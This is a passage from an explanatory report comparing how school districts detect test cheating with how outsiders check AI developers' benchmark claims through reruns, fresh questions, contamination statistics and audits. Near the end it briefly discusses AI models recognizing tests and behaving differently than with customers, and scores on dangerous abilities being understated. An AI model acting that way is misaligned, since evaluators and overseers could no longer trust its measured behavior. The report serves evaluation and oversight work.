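Chicago's experiment offers some support for the 80 percent figure, but the evidence came from suspected classes, some of which were probably honest, so the true share among classes where staff cheated could be higher. It could also be lower, because scores fell by more than seven points in fewer than 60 percent of the classes with odd answers but ordinary gains.

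The 16 percent is a cautious limit rather than a best guess. If an eighteenth class resembled the other 17, it would have a 1 in 18 chance of having the largest drop, which gives the last row of the table. But the honest classes that a method flags may not resemble those 17. Some will have been flagged because they had a lucky day on the official exam, so their scores would tend to fall further on a retest. The Bayes' rule calculation here multiplies the two pieces of evidence together, which assumes that a flagged honest class is no more likely to drop than an unflagged one.

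Even an 89 percent chance of cheating leaves many innocent people at risk. In a district with 7,000 classrooms, about 190 would have both a flag and a large drop, and around 21 of those would be honest. The 89 percent also includes cheating by people other than the class's teacher. If the teacher is responsible in three-quarters of cases of cheating, the chance that the teacher cheated is only about two in three.

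### Cases that went the accused's way

In 1982, 14 pupils at Garfield High School in East Los Angeles were accused of cheating on the Advanced Placement calculus exam, a college-level test. Twelve agreed to a closely supervised retest that August, and all 12 passed. The film *Stand and Deliver* made them famous as victims of a false accusation.

Jay Mathews, who wrote a book about their teacher, Jaime Escalante, recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *Lessons for a lifetime* that ten of the former pupils later let him see their work on the first exam. Nine had made an identical error on one question, and two admitted that there had been some copying as time ran out. The tenth, Leticia Rodriguez, had solved the question differently and correctly. She earned the top score on both exams, but the delay in confirming her result contributed to a bad start at Princeton.

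The retest established whether the pupils could do calculus, which was what colleges most needed to know. It couldn't show whether they had copied an answer in the spring. Similarly, when a class's scores hold up on a retest, the teacher may still have given answers to children who would have done well anyway.

In Atlanta, the school district rehired four of the 38 principals named by state investigators. Its own follow-up inquiry had failed to substantiate the charges against them, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The district stated in settlements with three of them that it could not introduce enough admissible evidence of wrongdoing, and it told the fourth much the same in a letter. All four returned to administrative jobs outside schools.

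Cheating may still have taken place at these principals' schools. Two teachers at Fickett Elementary had confessed, and its principal was charged with having "created an environment that encouraged cheating" by telling teachers exactly how many pupils needed to pass. At F.L. Stanton Elementary, witnesses said the principal had stayed late during the week of testing, which is suspicious but also ordinary for a principal. The case against the principal of West Manor Elementary rested on erasures and a charge of poor supervision, with no confessions or witnesses. Superintendent Erroll Davis later said that she had acted responsibly to find out about misdeeds. About the others, he said only that a case either couldn't be made or had been found insufficient.

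*Cheating the Children* (Loughran and Comiskey, 1999), a report by the New York City school system's special commissioner of investigation, accused 52 educators at 32 schools, largely on the word of pupils and colleagues. One teacher denied marking pupils' wrong answers on scrap paper, but eight pupils contradicted the denial. Some scores supported the testimony. One girl rose from the 12th percentile in reading to the 81st with help, then fell to the 19th the next year. The school board's scanners had been counting erasures for years, but officials rarely looked at the counts unless someone complained.

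*N.Y.C. Probe Levels Test-Cheating Charges* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the schools chancellor, Rudolph Crew, promised to fire the guilty as quickly as possible, although tenured staff would first have hearings. The teachers' union then hired a firm run by a former prosecutor, Thomas Thacher, to examine the accusations. Thacher found evidence of cheating in some cases but not in others. He said that some teachers had used old exams for practice without realizing that the questions would be used again, and that pupils who described changing their answers had been talking about practice tests.

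Reid (2001), in *N.Y.C. Union Report Blasts Cheating Probe*, reports that Thacher also criticized the investigators for ignoring evidence in teachers' favor and never interviewing many of the accused. Loughran and Comiskey say that everyone they named had a chance to speak but many declined. Both accounts could be true. Loughran and Comiskey, unlike Atlanta's investigators, did not hold silence against anyone.

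By the union's count, 17 educators resigned, retired or were fired, and at least two of those fired got their jobs back after hearings. The commissioner, Edward Stancik, said that none of the accused had been cleared of all wrongdoing. FairTest's *Questionable Cheating Allegations* says that the charges against dozens of teachers were "quietly dropped", which may be true of many cases but doesn't fit the 17 departures. The union paid for Thacher's report and Stancik was defending his own, so neither is a neutral source on how many of the 52 had cheated.

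Better use of the scores and erasures could have settled some of the disputes. If a pupil was describing a practice test, the real test should have no unusual corrections and the official score should not have risen suddenly. Erasures alone would not have been enough, because some of the accused had pupils work on scrap paper first to avoid leaving any.

Michigan officials seem to have trusted their flags too much. According to FairTest, they published a list of 67 schools with suspiciously similar answers before contacting any of them. The state later cleared 46 after educators showed that the similarities could have had other causes, such as pupils memorizing phrases from a textbook. If all those clearances were correct, cheating occurred in at most 21 of the 67 flagged schools, or 31 percent.

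### What each decision requires

The law usually requires more proof when an accusation could do more harm to the accused. The claim that must be proved also differs, because a testing company can cancel a score it doubts, but an employer needs to show that a particular person did something wrong.

| Decision | What needs to be shown | Typical standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a score | The score may not be valid | Good reason for doubt, or "substantial evidence" |
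| Dismiss a tenured teacher | This person broke the rules | Set by state law and contract, with a right to a hearing |
| Revoke a license | This person violated professional rules | Usually "more likely than not", though some states require more |
| Convict | This person committed a crime | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

Under New York's law on questioned scores (New York State Senate, *Due process*, 2014), irregular statistics are enough to open a case. The testing agency must then send the test taker a summary of its evidence and allow 15 working days for a reply. It can cancel the score only if an investigation produces "substantial evidence", which in law means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. This standard can be lower than "more likely than not". Even then, the test taker can choose a free private retest, a refund, arbitration, or court review.

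In New York's leading case, Brian Dalton's score on the SAT, the college entrance exam, rose from 620 in May 1991 to 1,030 that November, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *N.Y. High Court Hears Case of SAT Scores*. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, automatically reviewed any gain of more than 350 points. Two handwriting experts told ETS that different people had filled in the two answer sheets, and ETS moved to cancel the November score.

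Dalton's family hired an expert who reached the opposite conclusion. Dalton also showed that he had been ill with mononucleosis in May and had since taken a preparation course, where his practice results matched his November score. A proctor and two other test takers said they had seen him at the November exam.

In *Dalton v Educational Testing Serv* (1995), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) did not have to prove that Dalton had cheated or gather its own evidence. Dalton's contract with ETS allowed it to cancel a score if it had reason to question it. But ETS had invited Dalton to submit evidence, so it had to consider that evidence in good faith. Several members of its review board had testified that they thought his presence at the exam was irrelevant and that only a successful retest would validate the score.

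The judges therefore ruled that ETS had broken the contract, but ordered it to reconsider the score, not release it. They reasoned that forcing testing companies to release doubtful scores would undermine everyone's scores. *Court Backs Test-Taker in Suit Against ETS* (Ponessa, 1996) reports that the vote was 5 to 2 and that both sides claimed victory.

The ruling is a sensible model for handling flags. Dalton's gain led ETS to examine the handwriting, which was a separate kind of evidence. His illness made the gain less surprising, and the witnesses gave direct evidence about whether an impostor had taken the exam. An investigator who ignores such evidence leaves out information needed to estimate the probability of cheating.

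The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, also focus on fair procedure. They say that test takers should learn what kind of evidence a program is using against their scores and have a timely chance to answer it. They don't specify how many standard deviations would make statistical evidence sufficient on its own.

Firing a teacher is harder to justify from statistics. Davis said that job protections required Atlanta's school district to clearly prove wrongdoing before it could fire a teacher. A hearing may also reject an investigator's finding. In New York, the school system's investigators substantiated charges that an educator at Cobble Hill had covered up tampering with state exams, but a disciplinary proceeding ended with all the charges dismissed, according to a letter published by the City of New York.

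Some evidence, such as the Atlanta principals' refusal to answer questions, can count toward revoking a license but not toward a conviction.

### Whether extreme statistics are enough

Michael Bowers, one of Atlanta's lead investigators, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a principal should "absolutely" be held responsible when statistics strongly indicate cheating at the school. The state had flagged more than 70 percent of classrooms at two of the four rehired principals' schools. Innocent habits could explain a few flags, but it is hard to think of one that would affect most classrooms in one school and almost none of the state's other schools.

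People who know about cheating also have reasons to keep quiet. The principal of Gideons Elementary in Atlanta told teachers to "just stick to the story and it will go away", according to Wilson and colleagues. If a district can act only when someone talks, staff have a strong reason to stay silent. Education Week notes that statistical screening flags some schools that investigators later clear, but also consistently finds cheating that would otherwise go unnoticed.

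Lawyers for the rehired principals argued that the state had misused the statistics to accuse too many people, especially administrators. One of the lawyers, Warren Fortson, said that teachers had told pupils to cross out wrong answers and erase the marks later, and had given extra pencils to pupils who needed more erasers. That could raise the number of erasures, but it is a weaker explanation for wrong-to-right changes in most of a school's classrooms, unless the scanner often mistook the crossed-out choices for answers. The lawyers' more basic objection is still sound, because an erasure count cannot show what a principal knew or did.

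Bowers's argument is better suited to a charge of poor supervision, since a principal is responsible for test security no matter who changed the answers. Even that charge may be mistaken. At West Manor, the investigators blamed the principal for failing to monitor the exam properly, but the superintendent later concluded that she had acted responsibly.

The case for acting on statistics alone is strongest when the only question is whether to void a score. If a class is 20 standard errors above average and nobody can offer a plausible innocent cause, the district has good reason to distrust the result, even if it never learns who was responsible, and it can say so without accusing anyone.

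Voiding scores still does harm, usually to the pupils. Loughran and Comiskey found that New York's school board often deleted children's scores after a breach, sometimes without telling parents that anything had happened, and did little to punish the adults. A prompt retest would at least give those children a reliable score.

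## Independent reruns and fresh tests of AI developers' results

A school district can void a score without accusing anyone. Outsiders are often in a similar position when an AI company reports its own model's test score, because they mainly want to know whether the score is right. They have checked such scores by repeating the test, writing new questions, and reading the company's internal records.

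### Where the published scores come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of grading the answers. Developers usually run well-known benchmarks on a new model themselves and publish the scores at launch. They also choose the settings, such as how long the model can reason about each question, how many tries it gets, and what tools and supporting software (the "scaffold") it can use. Two honest testers who choose different settings can get quite different scores from the same model.

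Contamination can inflate a score without anyone intending it. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which can include benchmark questions and answers. A model trained on those questions does better on them than on new ones of the same kind, much as students do after a teacher drills them on an old copy of the exam.

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a chess-style rating, in which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time. The site let a small group of developers test several versions privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

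In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of that gain can be luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten equally good versions will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. The researchers then submitted several private versions to the real site and found that this could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

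Developers have good reasons to try several versions before a launch, and the winner may be the best. But its lead will tend to shrink in a new round of votes because of regression to the mean. Readers who don't know how many versions competed can't tell by how much.

### Repeating the test: o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known rerun tested OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that o3 could solve over 25 percent of the problems in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each question, while every other model solved less than 2 percent. On April 18, 2025, just after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch published its own result of about 10 percent.

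Luck in the choice of questions can't easily explain the gap. OpenAI probably used a version of the test with 180 problems, while Epoch used one with 290. If both were random samples from the same pool, the gap would have a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gap was four times as large.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on another benchmark before its release, said that the public version was a different model from the one it had tested. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's score. So OpenAI had probably not invented its result, but it had emphasized a score that its customers couldn't get from the product they later received.

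Epoch couldn't tell from the rerun how much each difference contributed, because the model, the computing power and the problems may all have changed at once. To find out, Epoch would have needed to run the December model on the same 180 problems, then change one thing at a time.

Epoch chose to check a prominent claim about its own benchmark. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) shows that Epoch also compared o3 with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and with other leading models. But each of Chicago's comparison classrooms had two scores, one from the school's test and one from the outsiders' retest. To learn whether a drop of 15 points was unusual, Epoch would have needed two scores for other developers' models as well, one from the developer and one from a rerun. The rerun of o3 led to calls for more scrutiny of benchmark claims, but by then OpenAI had newer models that did better than o3.

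Epoch wasn't fully independent either. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back. According to The Decoder, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch would use them. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

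The 50 hidden problems offer a rough check on that promise. If a model solved 25 percent of the 250 problems OpenAI could see but only 10 percent of the hidden ones, the gap would be about three standard errors and unlikely to be luck. If it solved 20 percent of the hidden ones, the gap would be less than one standard error and could easily be luck.

Other reruns are routine, not prompted by a suspicious claim. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, on many developers' models itself, as its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* explains. Using one tester for every model removes many of the differences in settings that made the o3 result so hard to interpret. But a rerun with the same public questions can't detect contamination, for the reason Cannell gave about school retests: a model that has memorized the answers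 will get them right again. The exam's makers have kept a separate private set of questions to check for memorization.

### Writing new questions

A fresh test is closer to the second exam that Chicago's pupils took, which used a different version of the Iowa Test. Researchers at the data company Scale AI created a fresh test for GSM8k, a popular benchmark of grade-school math problems. They commissioned a new set of problems, GSM1k, in the same style and of similar difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems.

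The researchers tested many leading models, not just those they suspected of overfitting, so that they could compare the models with one another. Evidence of overfitting (doing well on familiar questions without a matching ability on new ones) was concentrated in several families of models and appeared at almost every size within them. If the new problems had simply been harder, most models of similar ability would probably have done worse, including those in other families.

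Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to reproduce a GSM8k problem. Models more likely to do so tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This suggests that memorization partly explains the drops, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

Changing the numbers in existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with GSM8k and counted logical mistakes separately from arithmetic mistakes. The table shows how the rate of logical mistakes changed.

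| Model | Change in logical mistakes with new numbers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +6 points |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | +4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about +1 point |
| GPT-4o | about +1 point |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2 points |
| Phi-3 Mini 4K | −2 points |

The last two models give a rough idea of the noise. Memorizing the original questions wouldn't explain a higher score on the changed ones, so if 2-point gaps can arise in that direction, a 1-point gap in the other direction is no evidence of contamination. A 6-point gap is more suspicious, especially for a small model. But a model that has memorized the steps could still do well on the changed questions, because changing the numbers leaves the wording and the method of solution intact.

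Fresh questions lose their value once they circulate, which is a reason to keep them secret. But when questions are hidden, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or whether a developer has seen them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which discusses the risks of relying on private evaluators, counts Scale AI among the organizations that hide some or all of how they test models.

### Humanity's First Exam

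In November 2026, researchers at Google published a fresh test of whether a model that answers a simple question correctly once will get it right again, which an ordinary benchmark score doesn't show well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as an original question and three variations with, for example, different wording, objects or layout.

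The researchers tested 18 models from leading developers. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception was involved in 73 percent of the wrong answers.

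Much of this fall comes from requiring more correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time, and 16 in a row only 61 percent of the time. The two figures measure different things, so the lower one isn't evidence that anyone inflated the higher one, as a drop on GSM1k might be. A business that wants to automate a task will care more about the lower figure.

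In May and June 2026, the researchers tried candidate questions on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once in four tries. This is like writing an exam from questions that pupils have already missed. The resulting exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, so a score of 85.8 percent doesn't mean that the best models are unreliable on 14 percent of everyday questions. Any of the five models that took the final exam would also have been at some disadvantage, because the questions were chosen partly based on its mistakes.

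Google tested its own models alongside its competitors', so this wasn't a fully independent check, though it is somewhat reassuring that a competitor's model came first. Google has released only about a fifth of the prompts, which should slow contamination. It also began a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

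### Statistical tests for contamination

Some researchers use statistics to look for contamination, much as school districts look for odd answers. The results are best treated as signs of possible contamination, because a model can look contaminated for other reasons.

*ConStat* (2024) presents a method that compares a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a reference test, such as reworded questions or another benchmark of the same skill. It uses other models' scores to estimate how results on the two tests normally relate, then flags a model that does much better on the original benchmark than this relationship predicts. Like comparison classrooms, the other models show how much of a drop comes from the reference test being harder.

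The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 scored 86.35 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description. ConStat estimated that contamination accounted for 8.2 points of that score, and for at least 6 points with 95 percent confidence. The chance of such a result without contamination was below 0.01 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the estimate was 7.5 points, but the chance was higher, at 0.74 percent.

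The difference between those probabilities matters when researchers run many tests, as it does when a district checks thousands of classrooms. In 600 tests of clean models, they should expect six false flags at a 1 percent cutoff, but only 0.06 at a 0.01 percent cutoff. A result like the smaller model's could easily be a false flag, while one like the larger model's probably isn't.

Those error rates are valid only if the method's assumptions are true. To create known cases of contamination, ConStat deliberately trained models on GSM8k questions, much as Jacob and Levitt altered the answers of real classes. In a more realistic version, the questions appeared only once, mixed with ordinary training material. Models known to be clean are harder to find, because outsiders can rarely be sure what a developer's training data contained. If the models used for comparison are contaminated too, the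 test will miss some cases, just as widespread cheating made Georgia's erasure rule less sensitive.

*DCR* (2025) goes further and corrects the score. It estimates a contamination level for a model on a benchmark, then reduces the score by that proportion:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − contamination level)

Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.5 percent on GSM8k, and adjusting for its contamination level of 36.1 percent lowered that score by more than 21 points, to 38.0 percent. Yet when other researchers changed the numbers in GSM8k questions, a model of the same family and size made logical mistakes only about one percentage point more often.

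The two studies may have used different versions or settings, and the model may have learned solution methods that still work with new numbers. But if a third of its correct answers depended on remembering those particular questions, changing the numbers should have lowered its score much more. The correction therefore looks too large to give a good estimate of the model's score on new problems. A contamination level measures a model's exposure to the test, which doesn't always raise its score.

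Before any test is run, benchmark contamination is probably more likely than teacher cheating, because public benchmarks can so easily end up in training data. Since that can happen by accident, a flag for contamination is weaker evidence of misconduct than a flag for teacher cheating.

### Reading the company's records

Some claims about AI have no public test to rerun. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discusses in its Risk Reports how much AI is speeding up the company's research. An outsider needs Anthropic's internal data to check this.

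METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that rerunning a benchmark couldn't have revealed. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do such research by itself.

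The access varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that METR's staff reviewed another section of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version, and that the company could veto publication. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its November assessment. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and other internal figures, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as "employee-like access". METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

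The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

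The numerical difference is tiny, but a factor of two mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimates of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

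| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The third row shows why comparison models matter here too. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean that the higher estimate overstates the acceleration. METR also based its overall judgment on other internal evidence, and its staff weren't unanimous.

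Readers can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to keep confidential details from helping other developers move faster. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had invited it in, supplied the records, and could decline its requests for data. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It was therefore more like an auditor reading a school's files than like Chicago's outside testers, who gave the exam and guarded the answer sheets.

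There is still some reason to trust METR's judgment. It published a finding that was awkward for the company it depended on for access, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that publishing the details would hurt Anthropic's business and help rival labs speed up. According to Brinsa, METR itself wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz also reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

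## Designing spot-checks of AI results on the classroom model

When Epoch's rerun of o3 gave a much lower score than OpenAI had announced, nobody could say how unusual such a drop was. Chicago's retest avoided that problem because Jacob and Levitt predicted which classes' scores would fall and included comparison classrooms. Outsiders could check AI developers' results similarly. The procedure below is extrapolated from the Chicago design and is not an existing program.

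### The steps

A spot-check covers a selection of reported results, each one model's score on one benchmark. Before testing anything, the auditors write down which results they suspect, why, and how far they expect each to fall. They might suspect a score far above the model's results on similar benchmarks, or one whose settings the developer hasn't disclosed. They give the list to someone outside the team so they can't find a pattern afterward and present it as a prediction.

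Next, they add results they don't suspect, from the same benchmarks where possible. Some should be strong results with no flags, like Chicago's "gains only" classes, to show how much of a drop is regression to the mean. Others should be random picks, to show how much an ordinary score changes when outsiders give a new test. Graders shouldn't know which group a result belongs to. Mixing the groups also makes being on the list less damaging for a developer.

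Outside staff then test every model on fresh questions that no developer has seen, which rules out memorized answers and stops a developer from choosing its best run. They should also rerun the original questions with the developer's settings. Unlike pupils, who might remember an exam they have taken, a model normally retains nothing from earlier sessions unless someone trains it on them. If the score on the original questions is lower than the developer reported, this suggests a difference in settings or model version, or luck. A further drop on the fresh questions suggests that the change of questions made the difference.

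Fresh questions can leak when auditors send them to a company's servers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the EU can test AI models, lets officials make a company switch off any logging that could track their access.

The auditors also need the exact model version that earned the reported score, with the same tools, number of tries and computing power. Otherwise, the score may drop only because the company sells a different product from the one it tested, as may have happened with o3. If a company can't or won't supply that version, the auditors should report this, since a developer with something to hide has more reason to refuse.

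The test should take place soon after the developer publishes its score, because developers withdraw old versions and customers move on to new ones. In schools, the retest has to be prompt because the class keeps learning, whereas a stored model stays the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold.

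Before they see any scores, the auditors decide how large a drop will trigger an inquiry. Otherwise they could choose a threshold that catches a company they distrust or spares one they depend on. They should measure the drop against the comparison results.

They examine logs and question witnesses only after that, and only for results that crossed the threshold. Logs and testimony can help distinguish an accident from deceit, which scores alone can't do. The records could show whether the training data contained the questions, how many versions the company tried and who chose the published score. Staff should be able to answer without a manager in the room, unlike the teachers in Washington's reviews. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, extends whistleblower protections, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

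### A hypothetical audit of 20 results

Suppose auditors check 20 results, of which they have flagged ten. The table gives invented average changes from the reported scores, in percentage points.

| Group | Results | Change when outsiders rerun the old questions | Further change on fresh questions | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | −2 | −10 | −12 |
| Strong but not flagged | 5 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
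| Random | 5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The ten comparison results fall by an average of 3 points, so the flagged ones fall by 9 more:

−12 − (−3) = −9

Harder questions can't easily explain the 9-point difference, because the comparison models faced the same ones. Regression to the mean probably explains little of it, since strong unflagged results fell by only 4 points. Undisclosed settings aren't the main cause either, because 8 of the 9 points appear only with the fresh questions.

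The flagged models may have trained on the original questions, or their developers may have tuned them to the benchmark's style. The developers may also have tried many versions and published the one that happened to suit those questions. The scores can't show which of these happened or whether anyone meant to mislead.

The difference could also be partly luck. If the changes within each group have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points (6 × √(1/10 + 1/10)), and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. But this calculation treats the 20 results as independent. Suppose the flagged results come from two developers and the comparison results from two others, and results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error then rises to about 4.6 points, by the same formula as for classmates' erasures.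 The 9-point difference is less than two of these standard errors, too little to rule out chance.

Drawing both groups from the same developers would help, because anything peculiar to one company would affect both groups. But if a company had leaked questions throughout its training data, its comparison results would also be inflated, and the difference between the groups would be too small.

The average drop doesn't show which of the flagged results were inflated. An average of 12 points could come from six results that fell by 16 and four that fell by 6. If the auditors had set the bar at 10 points beyond the comparison average, or 13 in total, they would investigate only the six. Even good flags only partly predict how scores will change. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt found that how suspicious a class's answers looked explained slightly less than half of the variation in score changes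 on the retest.

The 9 points also don't show how common inflated scores are across the industry, because the five random results are too few to measure that. If one ordinary result in ten were inflated, five random picks would include no inflated results 59 percent of the time.

### How AI models differ from classrooms

Chicago had almost 7,000 classrooms, so the top 1 percent was a group of about 70. If only 15 developers report a score on a benchmark, one of them will be in the top 7 percent even if they are all honest, so a high percentile rank is weak evidence of cheating. Auditors can instead compare a score with a forecast based on the model's other results, but forecasts are least reliable for a new model that really is much better than earlier ones.

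Fatigue and nerves don't affect a model's retest score, and auditors can run the model many times to average out luck. But outside auditors may be worse than the developer at getting good answers from a model, which lowers its score much as low effort lowers a pupil's. Comparison results correct for this only if it lowers the flagged and comparison scores equally. If the flagged scores depended on elaborate prompts and tools while the comparison scores used simple ones, auditors would probably reproduce the simple setups more faithfully, and the flagged scores would fall further even if they were honest. Auditors could reduce this risk by letting each developer check the setup without seeing the questions. The rerun of the old questions should also reveal the problem.

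A model may recognize a test, perhaps from its artificial wording, and behave differently than it would with customers. This matters most when the test measures behavior, such as whether the model follows safety rules. If both the developer's test and the auditors' test are easy to recognize, the model may behave equally well on both, and the matching results will be misleading. Tasks taken from ordinary use would be harder to recognize as tests, but auditors couldn't be sure that the model hadn't recognized them.

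School staff wanted high scores, but an AI developer may prefer a low score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Auditors would then flag suspiciously low scores and look for a rise on the retest. Low scores tend to rise on a retest anyway because of regression to the mean, so the comparison group should include other low scores.

When auditors check whether a developer has understated a model's ability, poor work on their part can hide the problem. Suppose their setup lowers every model's score by 3 points, and the developer has understated its model's ability by 3 points. The two scores will match, and the developer will appear honest. Retesting results that aren't under suspicion would help, because those scores would fall by 3 points while the suspect one stayed level. Without that comparison, a careless check can make a dangerous model look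 safe, or lead to a false accusation if the auditors suspected that the original score was too high.

### Who could demand a check

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits in which outsiders use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and companies couldn't shop around for a favorable auditor. Several members of the group work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may have an interest in more auditing. The proposal covers safety and security, so it often wouldn't apply to an inflated score on a math benchmark.

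Recent laws go only part of the way toward such audits:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Officials can test models or appoint experts to do so |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No required audit, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No required audit |
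| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yearly audits of compliance from 2028 |

The EU has the strongest power to test AI models. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets its AI Office test a general-purpose model either to assess whether the company is complying with the law, when the information it has supplied isn't enough, or to investigate "systemic risks" across the EU. Under the detailed rules, officials can demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and anything else the company's employees can use. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

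These grounds would probably allow officials to retest a suspiciously low score on a test of a dangerous ability. They don't obviously cover an inflated score unrelated to safety, or a model that officials chose only for comparison, so the AI Office might need volunteers or publicly available models for its comparison group.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, a senior EU official, said the requests covered subjects including security and "external evaluation". They followed incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organizations, not doubts about benchmark scores. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests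 for information as the first stage of enforcement and testing a model as the second.

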